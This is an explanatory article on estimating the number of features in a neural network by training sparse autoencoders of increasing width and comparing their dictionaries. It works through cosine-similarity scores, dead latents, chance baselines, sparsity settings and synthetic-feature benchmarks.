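# Estimating how many features a network has by comparing sparse dictionaries of different widths

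## Features, sparse dictionaries and the unknown count

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one. It breaks that activity into components, and researchers hope that each component will stand for one recognisable property of the input, such as being written in French or mentioning a dog. They must choose the number of components before training, but nobody knows how many such properties a language model represents. In December 2022, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge suggested estimating that number by training a series of sparse autoencoders of increasing size on the same data and comparing what they learn. They described the idea in Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, a post of preliminary results from an AI safety company.

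### Activations, features and superposition

When a language model processes text, each layer produces a list of d numbers, called its activations. The list can be treated as a point in d-dimensional space, or as an arrow from the origin to that point. Conjecture trained a small model with d = 256 for its experiments. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) uses two text-embedding models, with 3,072 and 4,096 dimensions.

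A feature is a direction in activation space that stands for one property of the input. The activation vector contains some positive amount of that direction when the property is present and none when it is absent. The whole method depends on the assumption that networks store properties this way, which is known as the linear representation hypothesis.

A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to each other, but networks seem to represent more than d features. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) describes superposition as a network representing more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction instead of its own neuron. Some of the directions must then overlap, so reading off one feature also picks up traces of others. This does little harm as long as only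 a few features are active at once.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give an example small enough to check by hand. Take a plane, so that d = 2, and draw three arrows of length 1 at angles of 120° to each other:

f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), f₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

Suppose an input has the first property at strength 2 and neither of the others. Its activation vector is (2, 0). We can recover the feature strengths by taking the dot product of this vector with each arrow, which gives 2, −1 and −1, and replacing the negative numbers with zero. The result is 2, 0, 0, which is correct. The same method works for either of the other features alone, at any strength, so the plane can hold three features without loss when only one is active at a time. But if all three are active at equal strength, the arrows cancel, the activation vector is (0, 0), and no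 method can distinguish that input from one with no features.

### The generating model

The general form of this picture is the equation

x = Fz

Here x is the activation vector, and F is a matrix with d rows and N columns. Each column fᵢ is a feature direction of length 1. The vector z has N nonnegative entries, which give the strength of each feature on the current input. It is sparse, meaning most of its entries are zero. The activation x is the sum of zᵢfᵢ over i from 1 to N.

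An experimenter can use this equation to make synthetic data. She picks N directions, draws sparse vectors z at random, and multiplies. The resulting vectors imitate a network's activations, but she knows which features went into them. These are called planted features, and N is their true count. Conjecture drew 512 random directions in 256 dimensions and kept about five active per sample. To make the data a little more like language, its researchers also made the features' frequencies fall off exponentially along the list and made some features more likely to appear together than others.

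Later work planted more features per dimension than Conjecture, whose data had twice as many features as dimensions. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) used 256 features in 64 dimensions, a ratio of 4, and *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used 3,200 in 100, a ratio of 32.

In a real network, we can observe only x, and F, z and N are unknown. The task is to recover F from many activation vectors, which mathematicians call dictionary learning.

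### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) attempts this with a single hidden layer of m units, called latents. It has two halves. The encoder turns an activation vector into m latent activations, and the decoder turns those back into an approximation of the original vector:

c = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Dc

W is a table of weights and b a list of offsets, both of which the SAE learns in training. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, just as in the example in the plane. The decoder D has m columns of d numbers each, so every latent comes with a direction in activation space. The set of these directions is the SAE's dictionary. If training goes well, c approximates z and the columns of D approximate the columns of F, in some arbitrary order. (Many later SAEs add an offset to the decoder as well. Conjecture's had none.)

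Training adjusts W, b and D to make the following quantity small, on average over the data:

‖x − x̂‖² + α(c₁ + c₂ + … + cₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation vector and its approximation. The second is the L1 penalty, which grows with the total size of the SAE's latent activations and so pushes most of them to zero. The experimenter sets α, the weight of the penalty. Conjecture also fixed the length of the decoder's columns at 1. Otherwise, training could make the penalty negligible by shrinking every latent activation and lengthening the decoder directions to compensate.

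The usual measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of latents active on one input. An L1 penalty controls L0 only indirectly, since the experimenter picks α and finds out afterwards how sparse the result is. The penalty also makes latents undershoot, even when their directions are right. A commenter on Conjecture's post gave the example of a single latent that must reproduce the number 2, where the loss is the squared error plus the latent's size. This loss is lowest when the latent's value is 1.5.

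TopK SAEs avoid both problems by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest latent activations on each input, with the rest set to zero. L0 is then k by construction, or slightly less if fewer than k latents have positive values, and the loss no longer favors small activations.

The remaining choice is the width, m. It is the number of rows in W and of columns in D, so it must be set before training starts, and training cannot change it. In practice researchers choose it according to their computing budget. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with widths from 512 to 131,072 on the same embeddings. In their survey, Shi and colleagues report that a team at OpenAI went up to 16 million latents on activations from GPT-4. These widths are not feature counts. Shi and colleagues also report that the makers of Gemma Scope, a large public collection of SAEs, pointed out that 30 million latents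 would not amount to 30 million features.

Choosing a very large width to avoid estimating the number of features takes a lot of computation. Surplus latents can also be harmful, because a wider dictionary may replace one general latent with several narrower ones.

### Why low reconstruction error does not reveal the count

Reconstruction error does not always fall steadily with width and go flat at m = N, as the example in the plane shows. One dictionary of width four consists of the directions (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Any point in the plane is a sum of positive amounts of at most two of these directions, so the reconstruction error is zero on any data, even though the true count is three and only one of the four directions is a planted feature.

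The same trick works in any number of dimensions d: a dictionary with 2d latents, two per axis, can reconstruct every activation vector perfectly even if none of its latents matches a feature. For Conjecture's planted data, 2d happens to equal the true number of features, 512, so an SAE of the right width could have had no reconstruction error and still been wrong about nearly every direction.

Sparsity distinguishes the two dictionaries. To rebuild an input with only the second feature active, at strength 1, the planted dictionary uses one latent, for an L1 penalty of 1. The dictionary of axes needs two latents, at 0.5 and 0.87, for a penalty of 1.37. The penalty therefore favours the planted directions, but only while features mostly occur alone. If the first and second features are both active at strength 1, the penalty is 2 for the planted dictionary and again 1.37 for the axes.

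The sum of the error and the penalty doesn't have to go flat at N either. Suppose the planted dictionary has a fourth latent that points along f₁ + f₂. This latent is not a feature, but it represents the two features together with a penalty of 1 instead of 2. If they often appear together, adding it lowers the SAE's loss. Peng and colleagues compare this to inventing the word "sidewalktree" for someone who sees a tree by a sidewalk every morning. The loss can keep falling after m has passed N as long as some frequent combinations don't have their own latents.

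Conjecture got low reconstruction error but recovered the planted features poorly when the L1 penalty was too weak. Korznikov et al. and Plascencia each trained SAEs on data with planted features, and these SAEs reconstructed the data well but missed most of the features.

### What "the true count" means

The experimenter sets the true number of features in planted data, but it is a hypothesis that a real network has such a number, and that hypothesis could be false in several ways.

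The best argument that a network has a definite number of features is a theorem by Peng and colleagues. The theorem assumes that every activation is an exact sum of at most K features out of N, that the feature directions are distinct enough for the strengths to be recoverable, and that the inputs thoroughly cover every combination of K features. Under these conditions, N is a property of the network. No other dictionary with equally distinct directions can describe all the activations with the same N and K, none of any size can do it with a smaller K, and one with fewer than N directions must use at least 2K of them on some inputs. The theorem does not exclude wider dictionaries that contain the N directions and some spare ones, so a method for finding N has to detect when latents become superfluous.

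All of this assumes that the features exist. Peng and colleagues say explicitly that their theorem does not prove this, and they remark that one could doubt the assumption because the conclusion is so strong. They also note that two features that always occur together in the data cannot be separated. Such a pair would be counted as one feature, so even in the best case N depends on the texts as well as on the network.

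*Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, asks whether an SAE recovers features the network really uses or imposes new coordinates that make the activations easier to describe. If it only imposes coordinates, there may be no definite number of features to find. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) compares counting features to measuring a coastline, where a finer ruler gives a longer coast, possibly without limit. In its experiments on small networks trained on a simple logical task, the number of features levelled off as the dictionary grew if the L1 penalty was strong enough, but kept climbing if the penalty was weak.

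A network may not represent every property as a single direction. Shi and colleagues describe work in which a language model's representations of the days of the week lie on a circle in a two-dimensional plane, though researchers dispute how to interpret this. It is unclear whether the circle should count as one feature, two or seven. Conjecture's researchers had a similar doubt about their own language-model data and suggested that a spread of directions might represent a feature better than any single direction.

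### The proposal of December 2022

The proposal needs two measurements that work without knowing F. The first is cosine similarity, which for two vectors u and v is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite, whatever their lengths. Any two of the three arrows in the plane have a cosine similarity of −0.5. The axis direction (0, 1) has a similarity of 0.87 with f₂, so a wrong direction can still have a fairly high similarity, especially in so few dimensions.

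The second measurement is the number of dead latents, which are those that have not activated over some stated number of inputs. Training does not correct a ReLU latent that stays at zero on every input, so it tends to stay dead. The count depends on how many inputs are checked. Conjecture looked at a final stretch of training batches, whereas Plascencia calls a latent alive if it exceeds a tiny threshold on at least one of 65,536 test inputs. A latent for a property that appears once in a million inputs would probably count as dead on that test, even if its direction were accurate.

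The proposal is to train SAEs of increasing width on the same activations and measure how closely the directions in each dictionary match those in the wider ones. This agreement should rise with width and stop rising at N, the number of features, because dictionaries that contain the true features must resemble each other, while wrong ones can differ in many ways. Dead latents should be almost absent up to N and appear beyond it, where there are more latents than features to represent.

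## Scoring agreement between a smaller and a larger dictionary

To measure how closely two dictionaries agree, Conjecture's researchers used mean max cosine similarity (MMCS), which they had first used to check SAEs against planted features. For each planted feature, they found the latent with the most similar direction and averaged those similarities. To compare widths without knowing the features, they used the smaller of two learned dictionaries in place of the planted features.

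### Mean max cosine similarity

Suppose the smaller dictionary S has m latents with directions s₁, …, sₘ, and the larger dictionary L has directions l₁, l₂ and so on. The score is

MMCS(S, L) = (1/m) × Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(sᵢ, lⱼ)

The steps are:

1. Divide every decoder column in both dictionaries by its length, unless training has already fixed the lengths at 1.
2. Take the dot product of each direction in S with every direction in L. These are the cosines.
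3. For each latent in S, keep only the highest cosine.
4. Average these m numbers.
5. Do the same with every other dictionary in the series that is wider than S, and average the results.

The score depends on the sign of the cosine but not on the order of the latents. Latent activations are never negative, so a latent pointing opposite to a feature cannot represent it, and a cosine of −1 is a bad match.

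Step 5 makes the score less reliable as the width grows. In a series with widths 256, 512, 1,024, 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192, the narrowest dictionary has five wider ones to compare with, the 4,096-wide dictionary has one, and the widest has none, so it gets no score. The series must therefore include at least one width larger than the N it is meant to find.

The score is also not symmetric. If S contains only f₁ from the previous section's three arrows in the plane, and L contains f₁ and f₂, then MMCS(S, L) is 1 because the only latent in S has an exact match in L. In the other direction, f₁ still scores 1, but f₂ scores −0.5, its cosine with f₁, so MMCS(L, S) is 0.25. The procedure always averages over the smaller dictionary because the larger one should contain directions that don't fit in the smaller one, and these shouldn't lower the score.

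### The four cases

Conjecture's report applies its premise, that right dictionaries must agree while wrong ones can differ, to four cases:

- **Both dictionaries have width N.** Each learns the N features, and the score is as high as it can be.
- **The smaller one is too small.** Its latents are blends of features that tend to occur together, and the score is lower. (The report mentions that it might learn only the most common features instead. In that case its latents would have good matches and the score need not be lower at all.)
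- **The smaller one has width N and the larger one is too large.** The larger dictionary contains the N features along with some dead latents and perhaps some duplicates. Taking the maximum skips over these, so the score is about as high as in the first case.
- **Both are too large.** The live latents match, but the smaller dictionary now has dead latents of its own. They have no good match in the larger dictionary, and they count towards the average. The score is fairly high, but lower than when the smaller dictionary has width N.

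If this is right, the score peaks when the smaller dictionary has width N.

The list leaves out pairs in which both dictionaries are too small, and any series that starts well below N will contain some. The premise that wrong dictionaries disagree is weakest for these pairs. Suppose the first and second features nearly always occur together, and two undersized SAEs both merge them into one latent. The two latents have a cosine of 1 even though both are wrong. If one SAE instead merges the first feature with the second while the other merges it with the third, the cosine is only 0.5 (for features at right angles). Whether wrong dictionaries disagree therefore depends on whether the data favour one particular mistake.

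Experiments on data with planted features provide some evidence for the premise. *Position* (2025), which argues that interpretability researchers should care more about whether repeated training runs find the same features, reports that agreement between two learned dictionaries correlates strongly with how well they recover the planted features. However, the correlation is strongest when the SAE's size matches the data, and the matching size is what the procedure is meant to find.

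### An example with 100 features

Suppose there are N = 100 features, so close to orthogonal that we can treat the cosine between any two as zero. We train SAEs with widths of 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800, using the last only as a larger dictionary to compare with the 400-wide one.

Suppose every latent at width 50 merges two features equally, so that a typical direction is (f₁ + f₂)/√2. All the wider dictionaries contain f₁ and f₂ separately. The merged latent's cosine with either is 1/√2, so the score at width 50 is 0.71. This is the c = 1 case of a formula in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026), in which a direction made of one feature plus c times another at right angles to it has a cosine of 1/√(1 + c²) with the first.

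At width 100 every latent is a feature and has an exact match, so the score is 1. At width 200, 100 latents match exactly and the other 100 are dead. A dead latent still has a direction, and some direction in the larger dictionary will be closest to it. Say that this best cosine is 0.3. Then the score is

(100 × 1 + 100 × 0.3) / 200 = 0.65

At width 400 there are 300 dead latents, and the score is (100 × 1 + 300 × 0.3) / 400 = 0.475.

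| Width | Live latents | Dead latents | Score, all latents | Score, live latents only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 200 | 100 | 100 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| 400 | 100 | 300 | 0.475 | 1.00 |

The last two columns explain why people describe the heuristic in two ways. Conjecture's researchers predicted a peak in MMCS and reported one in their planted data. But *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Small Transformers*, a post from June 2023, says that MMCS rises rapidly with width and then plateaus. The two descriptions are compatible, because dropping the dead latents from the average turns the peak into a plateau. Anyone who publishes such a curve should say whether the average includes dead latents, because the theory predicts a drop after N if it does, while a drop is a sign of trouble if it doesn't.

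The peak can be misleading when N falls between two of the widths. Suppose N is 150 and the widths are the same as before. The 100-wide dictionary could cover all the features with 50 pure latents and 50 merged pairs, for a score of about 0.85. The 200-wide dictionary has 150 exact matches and 50 dead latents, for a score of 0.825. The score then peaks at width 100, even though that dictionary is too small and the next one contains every feature. In this idealised case, the number of matched latents at width 200 gives N exactly, because all 150 live latents score 1.

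### How high a score chance produces

The dead latents had a similarity of 0.3 because even a random direction has some similarity to its nearest neighbour in any large dictionary. The larger the dictionary, the closer that neighbour will be.

For two random directions in d dimensions, the cosine is roughly normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d. The largest of m independent draws from a normal distribution is about √(2 ln m) standard deviations above the mean. Multiplying the two gives a rough chance level for the best cosine:

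√(2 ln m / d)

The score expected by chance is about 0.47 for d = 64 and m = 1,024, but about 0.08 for d = 4,096 and m = 131,072. So a score of 0.5 could be close to meaningless in a small model and far above chance in a large one.

The formula gives values that are somewhat too high when d is small. *Rank-Extreme Association of Gaussian Vectors and Low-Rank Detection* (2013) proves that for large m, the best cosine between a random direction and any m directions, however they are arranged, is very unlikely to exceed √(1 − m^(−2/(d−1))) by much. With d = 64 and m = 1,024, this limit is 0.44, below the formula's 0.47. *Spherical Cap Packing Asymptotics and Rank-Extreme Detection* (2015) has a more exact theorem that gives the whole distribution of the best match when the directions are random. The theorem is for the absolute value of the cosine, so m has to be halved to apply it here, which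 gives a typical best cosine of about 0.39. In 4,096 dimensions the correction is small, from 0.08 to 0.07.

The chance level also affects the shape of the curve. In 4,096 dimensions, the highest cosine between a random direction and 800 others is about 0.05. Using this value instead of 0.3 in the example lowers the score at width 400 from 0.475 to 0.29. The peak at N is therefore sharper in larger models if the average includes the dead latents.

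Some researchers report agreement as a multiple of chance, which is useful for ruling out luck but not for comparing models with different dimensions, because chance agreement is lower in higher dimensions. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu derives the chance level from the statistics of random unit vectors, and the result is within 0.03% of measured values for dimensions from 128 to 1,024. For SAEs of equal width on a small transformer that does arithmetic modulo 113, with d = 128, Liu reports agreement of 0.73, or 2.44 times chance. This puts chance at about 0.30, so even perfect agreement would be only 3.3 times chance. For one layer of Pythia-410M, a larger language model with 1,024 dimensions, Liu reports 4.3 to 4.7 times chance. Chance there is at most about 0.12 for the widths in question, so the agreement itself must be below 0.6, which is lower than the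 small transformer's 0.73.

All these calculations assume that unrelated latents are equally likely to point in any direction. If a network's activations mostly lie in a small part of the space, training will pull unrelated latents towards that part, making them more alike than the formula predicts and the true chance level higher.

### Learned dictionaries against random ones

The 2023 replication used 128-dimensional activations from one layer of a six-layer transformer. The latents' best cosines fell into two groups rather than spreading out around their average. One group consisted of nearly exact matches, and the other lay between about 0.25 and 0.4, where random directions would also fall.

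*[Research Update] Sparse Autoencoder features are bimodal*, a post from the same month, looked into the second group. It used six SAEs that differed in width, from 256 to 8,192, and in their random starting points, all with the same L1 penalty. Comparing the 1,024-wide dictionary with the 8,192-wide one gave two peaks, near 1 and near 0.3. The post then compared random dictionaries of the same two sizes, made by drawing every entry from a normal distribution. Below a cosine of 0.5, the histograms for learned and random dictionaries looked almost the same. (For these sizes, the 2015 theorem gives a typical best cosine of 0.33.)

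The post measured the resemblance with earthmover distance, the least work needed to reshape one histogram into another, counting both how much has to move and how far. Four sets of scores from random dictionaries were mostly closer to each other than to the learned set, but the distances were within a factor of two, and in one case the learned set was closer to a random set than that set was to another random one. The post also computed random scores against 16,384 directions instead of 8,192. These were much further from all the other sets, though doubling the number of directions raises the typical best cosine by only about 0.01. So the measure is sensitive to small differences, and it showed hardly any between the unmatched latents and random directions. The resemblance was similar at widths of 2,048 and 4,096, and weaker at 512.

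The post suggests that the unmatched latents could be dead, could be fitting noise, or could be meaningful features that the larger dictionary happened to miss, but it doesn't determine which. The replication reports that many of the unmatched latents at width 2,048 were never used, which supports the first explanation for at least those latents. If all the unmatched latents are dead, dropping them from the average leaves a plateau, as in the example. If many are alive, the score will keep falling with width even if the average excludes the dead ones.

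In the post, a latent's best cosine with one larger dictionary also predicted its best cosine with another well. In a plot of the 1,024 latents' scores with the 2,048-wide dictionary against their scores with the 4,096-wide one, most points were near (1, 1) or (0.3, 0.3). Latents in this model therefore rarely match in one larger dictionary but not in another, so averaging over several, as in step 5, loses little information.

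Averaging over latents can hide an increase in the number of matches. More than 90% of the latents in the 256-wide dictionary had a close match in a larger one, but less than 25% did in the 4,096-wide dictionary. If we treat the two peaks as exactly 1 and 0.3, the average falls from above 0.93 to below 0.48. Someone who saw only the averages might conclude that the wider SAEs had found fewer reproducible directions, but the number of matched latents rose over the same range of widths. The average fell because the number of unmatched latents rose faster.

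### Counting matches instead of averaging

An alternative to averaging the best cosines is to report the share of latents whose best cosine is above a threshold. *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers* (2025) reports both measures for a transformer that processes molecules, comparing SAEs with expansion factors of 8 and 16. In layer 1, the average is 0.94, and over 80% of the smaller dictionary's latents have a match above 0.9. In layers 3 to 5, the average is still about 0.90, but only 55 to 65% of latents have a match above 0.9.

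These unmatched latents differ from the ones in the 2023 posts. If 60% of latents match perfectly and the average is 0.90, the remaining 40% must average 0.75, or more if the matches are less than perfect. This is too high for most of them to be random directions unless the dimension is tiny. They could be blends of features, or somewhat different versions of the same feature in each dictionary. Fewer good matches and more noise could also produce the same average, so the histogram is worth checking before interpreting the curve.

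A threshold also has to be high enough to exclude blends. By the formula for mixed directions, a latent can contain a second feature at up to 48% of the strength of the first and still have a cosine above 0.9 with the first. Peng and colleagues use a threshold of 0.7, which an equal blend of two features at right angles passes with a cosine of 0.71. At that threshold, every latent in the 50-wide dictionary from the example with 100 features would count as matched, although none of them is a feature.

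MMCS also ignores duplicates, a weakness that Conjecture's researchers acknowledged. If the smaller dictionary contains the same feature twice, both copies can match a single latent in the larger one, and both score 1. One-to-one matching prevents this by using each latent in the larger dictionary at most once. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) compares the two methods on SAEs of equal width and different random seeds, trained on a small language model. MMCS is slightly higher than the one-to-one score, and the two follow very similar trends as width, sparsity and training time change. The latents that score higher under MMCS are those whose closest match is already paired with another latent. Duplicates therefore seem to be a minor problem, at least for those SAEs.

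Peng and colleagues match directions one-to-one and count a direction as persistent only if it has a partner above a similarity threshold in every larger dictionary in the series. Of the directions in their 4,096-wide SAEs, 72.6% are persistent for one embedding model and 69.4% for the other, with comparisons up to a width of 131,072. The similarity expected by chance in such a high-dimensional space is below 0.1, so chance cannot explain matches at 0.7.

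Some of these matches may still be blends, but a stricter rule can help detect them. Peng and colleagues also compute an "exclusive matching", which keeps a pair only if neither direction has another candidate above the threshold. An equal blend of two features has two candidates in a dictionary that contains both, so the rule rejects it. When they compared SAEs of equal width trained on different collections of text, the stricter rule lowered the share of matched directions only from 26–59% to 25–57%. Few of the matches in that comparison can therefore have been equal blends of two features that the other dictionary had separated.

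## Setting sparsity and training budget across the widths

Agreement between dictionaries can indicate the number of planted features, N, only if an SAE with N latents learns those features. SAEs did this over a wide range of settings in Conjecture's test, but they did not in most later tests, which used harder data, even when they had the correct width.

### The 2022 test

To make some of the 512 planted features occur together, Conjecture drew 512 numbers for each input from a normal distribution with a fixed random covariance matrix, and converted each number to a probability with the standard normal cumulative distribution function. They then applied the exponential decay and rescaled the probabilities to keep about five features active on average. They drew the strength of each active feature from a uniform distribution.

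With 512 latents, the SAE recovered the planted features when the L1 coefficient α was between about 0.03 and 0.3. Too many latents were active below that range, and too few above it, with none active as α increased further.

The researchers then varied the width and got the result the estimator depends on. Dictionaries with one to eight times as many latents as features contained almost all the planted directions, and recovery fell only slowly as the width grew. The score here was an average over the planted features, so surplus latents could not lower it.

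When Conjecture also varied the penalty α, they found that wider dictionaries needed larger values. Reusing a penalty chosen at one width is therefore unsafe, since another width may look bad only because its penalty is wrong. Conjecture concluded that one has to search over width and penalty together. With six widths and five penalties, that means training 30 SAEs instead of six.

### Dividing the penalty by the width

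Part of this interaction came from a mistake. Conjecture had divided the L1 term by the number of latents, so the penalty was really

(α/m) × (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₘ)

In a later comment on the post, Sharkey called dividing the penalty by m "pretty silly". He had wanted to keep the penalty per latent roughly constant as dictionaries grew. But if the number of features in the data is fixed, a wider dictionary should not have more active latents, so dividing by m weakens the penalty on the active ones. Sharkey credits Logan Smith with noticing the problem while working on the paper by Huben, Cunningham and colleagues.

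Suppose an SAE with 512 latents has learned all the features, and we add 3,584 latents that never activate. The sum of latent activations stays the same, but dividing it by 4,096 instead of 512 makes the penalty an eighth of what it was, so α has to be eight times larger to restore it. If the division were the only cause of the interaction, the good range for α of 0.03 to 0.3 at width 512 would become 0.24 to 2.4 at width 4,096, and only values between 0.24 and 0.3 would suit both.

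This matters for the estimate because the error grows with width. The widest dictionaries get the weakest penalty, so their latents may be the least accurate. Agreement could then drop at large widths because of the penalty, and a researcher might mistake that drop for a sign that m had passed N.

Removing the division doesn't make sparsity and width independent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, planted 50 features, with 11 active on average, and trained SAEs with only 25 latents. They reasoned that such an SAE should learn the 25 most frequent features, with 7.6 of those active on average. The latents were cleanest when L0 was near 7.6, but they still contained traces of the features that had no latent of their own.

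So the best L0 rises with width until m reaches N, and should then stay constant. A TopK series that uses the same k at every width will have the wrong k for some of them. An L1 penalty without the division lets L0 change with width, but not necessarily by the right amount.

### What happens when L0 is wrong

Lowering L0 can do harm beyond reducing reconstruction accuracy, as a small example adapted from a proof by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso shows. The example has two features at right angles, both with strength 1 when active, and an SAE with two latents that may use only one latent per input. The first feature occurs alone on 40% of inputs and together with the second on another 40%.

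Suppose the latents point along f₁ and f₂. The SAE reconstructs the first feature perfectly when it occurs alone, but when both occur it has to leave one out, for a squared error of 1. The average error is 0.4. If the first latent instead points along (f₁ + f₂)/√2, it reconstructs the pair perfectly and has an error of 0.5 when the first feature occurs alone, so the average is 0.2. The second latent still points along f₂ and reconstructs any inputs with that feature alone. The wrong dictionary has half the error of the right one, so training will move towards it.

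Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw this happen in a model with five features, two of them active on average. They started an SAE at the correct solution but set its L0 to 1.8 instead of 2, and made one feature tend to occur with the other four. During training, the latents for those four each picked up some of the fifth feature. When the fifth feature tended not to occur with the others, the four latents picked up a negative amount of it, and when the features were uncorrelated, the latents didn't mix them.

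In their data with 50 features, which had random correlations and frequencies from 34.5% down to 5%, they compared three values of L0:

- At the correct value of 11, the SAE learned all 50 features.
- At 18, it learned many of them and mixed up others.
- At 5, every latent was a mixture. The SAE's mean squared error was 2.73, while the planted dictionary, when also limited to an L0 of 5, had an error of 4.88.

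The direction in which L0 changes during training also matters. SAEs whose L0 was lowered from 20 to 11 over most of training learned the correct features, while those whose L0 was raised from 2 to 11 still had many wrong latents at the end. If L0 changes during training, it is therefore better to start above the target and decrease it.

*Position* found the same asymmetry with TopK SAEs, using 40 features in eight dimensions with exactly eight active. It tested every even k from 2 to 16, with five runs each. Recovery was best at k = 8, fell sharply below that and declined gently above it. The paper recommends choosing k about 1.2 to 1.5 times too high when in doubt. The best k matched the planted sparsity, but the uniqueness theorem the paper relies on doesn't guarantee this, because it requires at least twice as many dimensions as active features and this setting has eight of each.

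A low L0 could also distort the estimate in a way that a high one would not. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiments, the mixing follows the correlations in the data, not the random initialization, so two SAEs that are both too sparse could make the same mistakes and match each other well. *Position* is unclear about how often this happens. Its main text says that too small a k lowers agreement between runs, but its appendix lists high agreement with poor reconstruction as a warning sign that k is too small.

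### Choosing L0 without knowing the features

Reconstruction error cannot guide the choice of L0 in a real network, because it always improves as L0 rises.

Conjecture noticed that as the L1 coefficient α increased, the logarithm of the reconstruction error stayed roughly flat and then jumped. The L1 term also had a flat stretch before it dropped to zero. Feature recovery was good where the two flat stretches overlapped. This overlap helped in choosing α, but the researchers found it harder to read the right dictionary width from the same plots.

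Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose measuring how similar a dictionary's latents are to each other by averaging the absolute cosine similarity over all pairs. When L0 is wrong, many latents contain pieces of the same features, which raises the average. In their data with 50 features, the average was lowest at the correct L0 of 11, and for the SAEs with 25 latents it was lowest near 7.6.

They also tried this on two language models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, with SAEs of width 32,768. In both, the average rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. This was also roughly where the SAEs did best at sparse probing, a test of how well a few latents can predict known properties of the text. For Gemma, the curve was nearly flat over a long range above that, so they recommend using the measure to rule out bad values of L0, especially low ones, rather than to find the exact optimum. They also say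 that many publicly available SAEs have an L0 below 100. If they are right, someone who compares widths using public SAEs may be comparing dictionaries that are too sparse.

*Position* suggests choosing k by same-width agreement instead, which means training several SAEs with different seeds at each k and keeping the k at which they match best. This again multiplies the compute needed, and the shared mistakes just described can affect the result. A value of k is safer when both measures support it.

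### Recovery when width and sparsity are both correct

Even an experimenter who knows both numbers may not recover the planted features. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) gives a minimal example with two features at right angles and two latents. The first latent responds to both features and reconstructs each as an equal blend of the two, while the second never activates. The error is far from zero, but no small change to the encoder alone or the decoder alone reduces it, so training can get stuck there. The theory covers only reconstruction error and assumes that features rarely coincide, but it shows that having enough latents does not ensure that training uses them.

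The most favourable later result is for TopK. *Position* reports an average similarity to the planted features of 0.97 for TopK SAEs and 0.63 for L1 SAEs, with 16 features in eight dimensions, three of them active, and SAEs of exactly the right width. The L1 SAEs may have done no better than chance, because in eight dimensions the closest of 16 random directions typically has an absolute cosine of almost 0.7 with any given feature. One-to-one matching, which *Position* uses, lowers that chance level a little.

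Korznikov and colleagues made the problem much more crowded, with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions and 20 active on average. They argued that earlier tests had been too easy because they had only about twice as many features as dimensions. All their SAEs had the correct width and a target L0 of 20. They tried four types:

- TopK.
- BatchTopK, which keeps the largest activations across a whole batch of inputs, so that the number of active latents can vary between inputs.
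- JumpReLU, which gives each latent its own learned threshold.
- Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested parts of the dictionary to reconstruct the input on their own.

When all features were equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three methods recovered almost none. With BatchTopK, for example, only three of the 3,200 features had a match above 0.8. These three methods still explained about 67% of the variance in the data. The planted dictionary could have explained all of it because the data contain no noise, but a researcher working with a real network wouldn't know how much could be explained.

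In the second version of the data, feature frequencies ranged from about one input in 16 to one in 300,000, with a long tail of rare features. All four types explained about 71% of the variance. TopK now recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7 to 9%, almost all of them among the most frequent.

Plascencia tested plain L1 SAEs on 256 features in 64 dimensions, with four to eight active on average. Some features could occur only together with a "parent" feature. He counted a run as a recovery if every feature had its own latent with a cosine of at least 0.95. None of 200 runs met this standard, and neither did any of 3,300 further runs with a faster training method, though 1,100 of those had only 128 latents, too few to meet it. In the best setting with 256 latents, the median feature had a best cosine of 0.73, and about 23 of the 256 features had a match above 0.9. Chance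 would give a median of about 0.34, so the SAEs had learned something about the features but had closely matched very few of them.

Sparsity was part of the problem. In that best setting, about 115 latents were active on each input, though some only minutely, compared with about six active features. None of the five penalties Plascencia tried brought the number close to six. Even the strongest was mild. For a single latent that should have the value 2, it would lower the optimal value only to 1.99. Recovery was already getting worse at that strength, so a stronger penalty might not have helped, but the experiment does not rule out that it would.

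In the largest of these tests, the benchmark *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) planted 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with 34 active on average. The features have correlations and a long-tailed frequency distribution, and about two thirds belong to hierarchies in which, for example, a dog breed can occur only when "dog" does. They trained five types of SAE on 200 million samples each, with L0 between 15 and 45, and none recovered the features perfectly. They measured how well latents detect features with the F1 score, which is 1 for a detector without false alarms or misses. Matryoshka SAEs did best with about 0.88, whereas simple classifiers trained with the correct answers averaged 0.97 on the 4,096 most frequent features.

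All these SAEs had 4,096 latents, a quarter of the true count, because the authors assume that SAEs on language models are always too narrow. We therefore cannot use the benchmark's published results to determine whether an SAE of width N finds N features. They are more relevant to the left side of the agreement curve, where every dictionary is too small.

### Which conditions allow recovery

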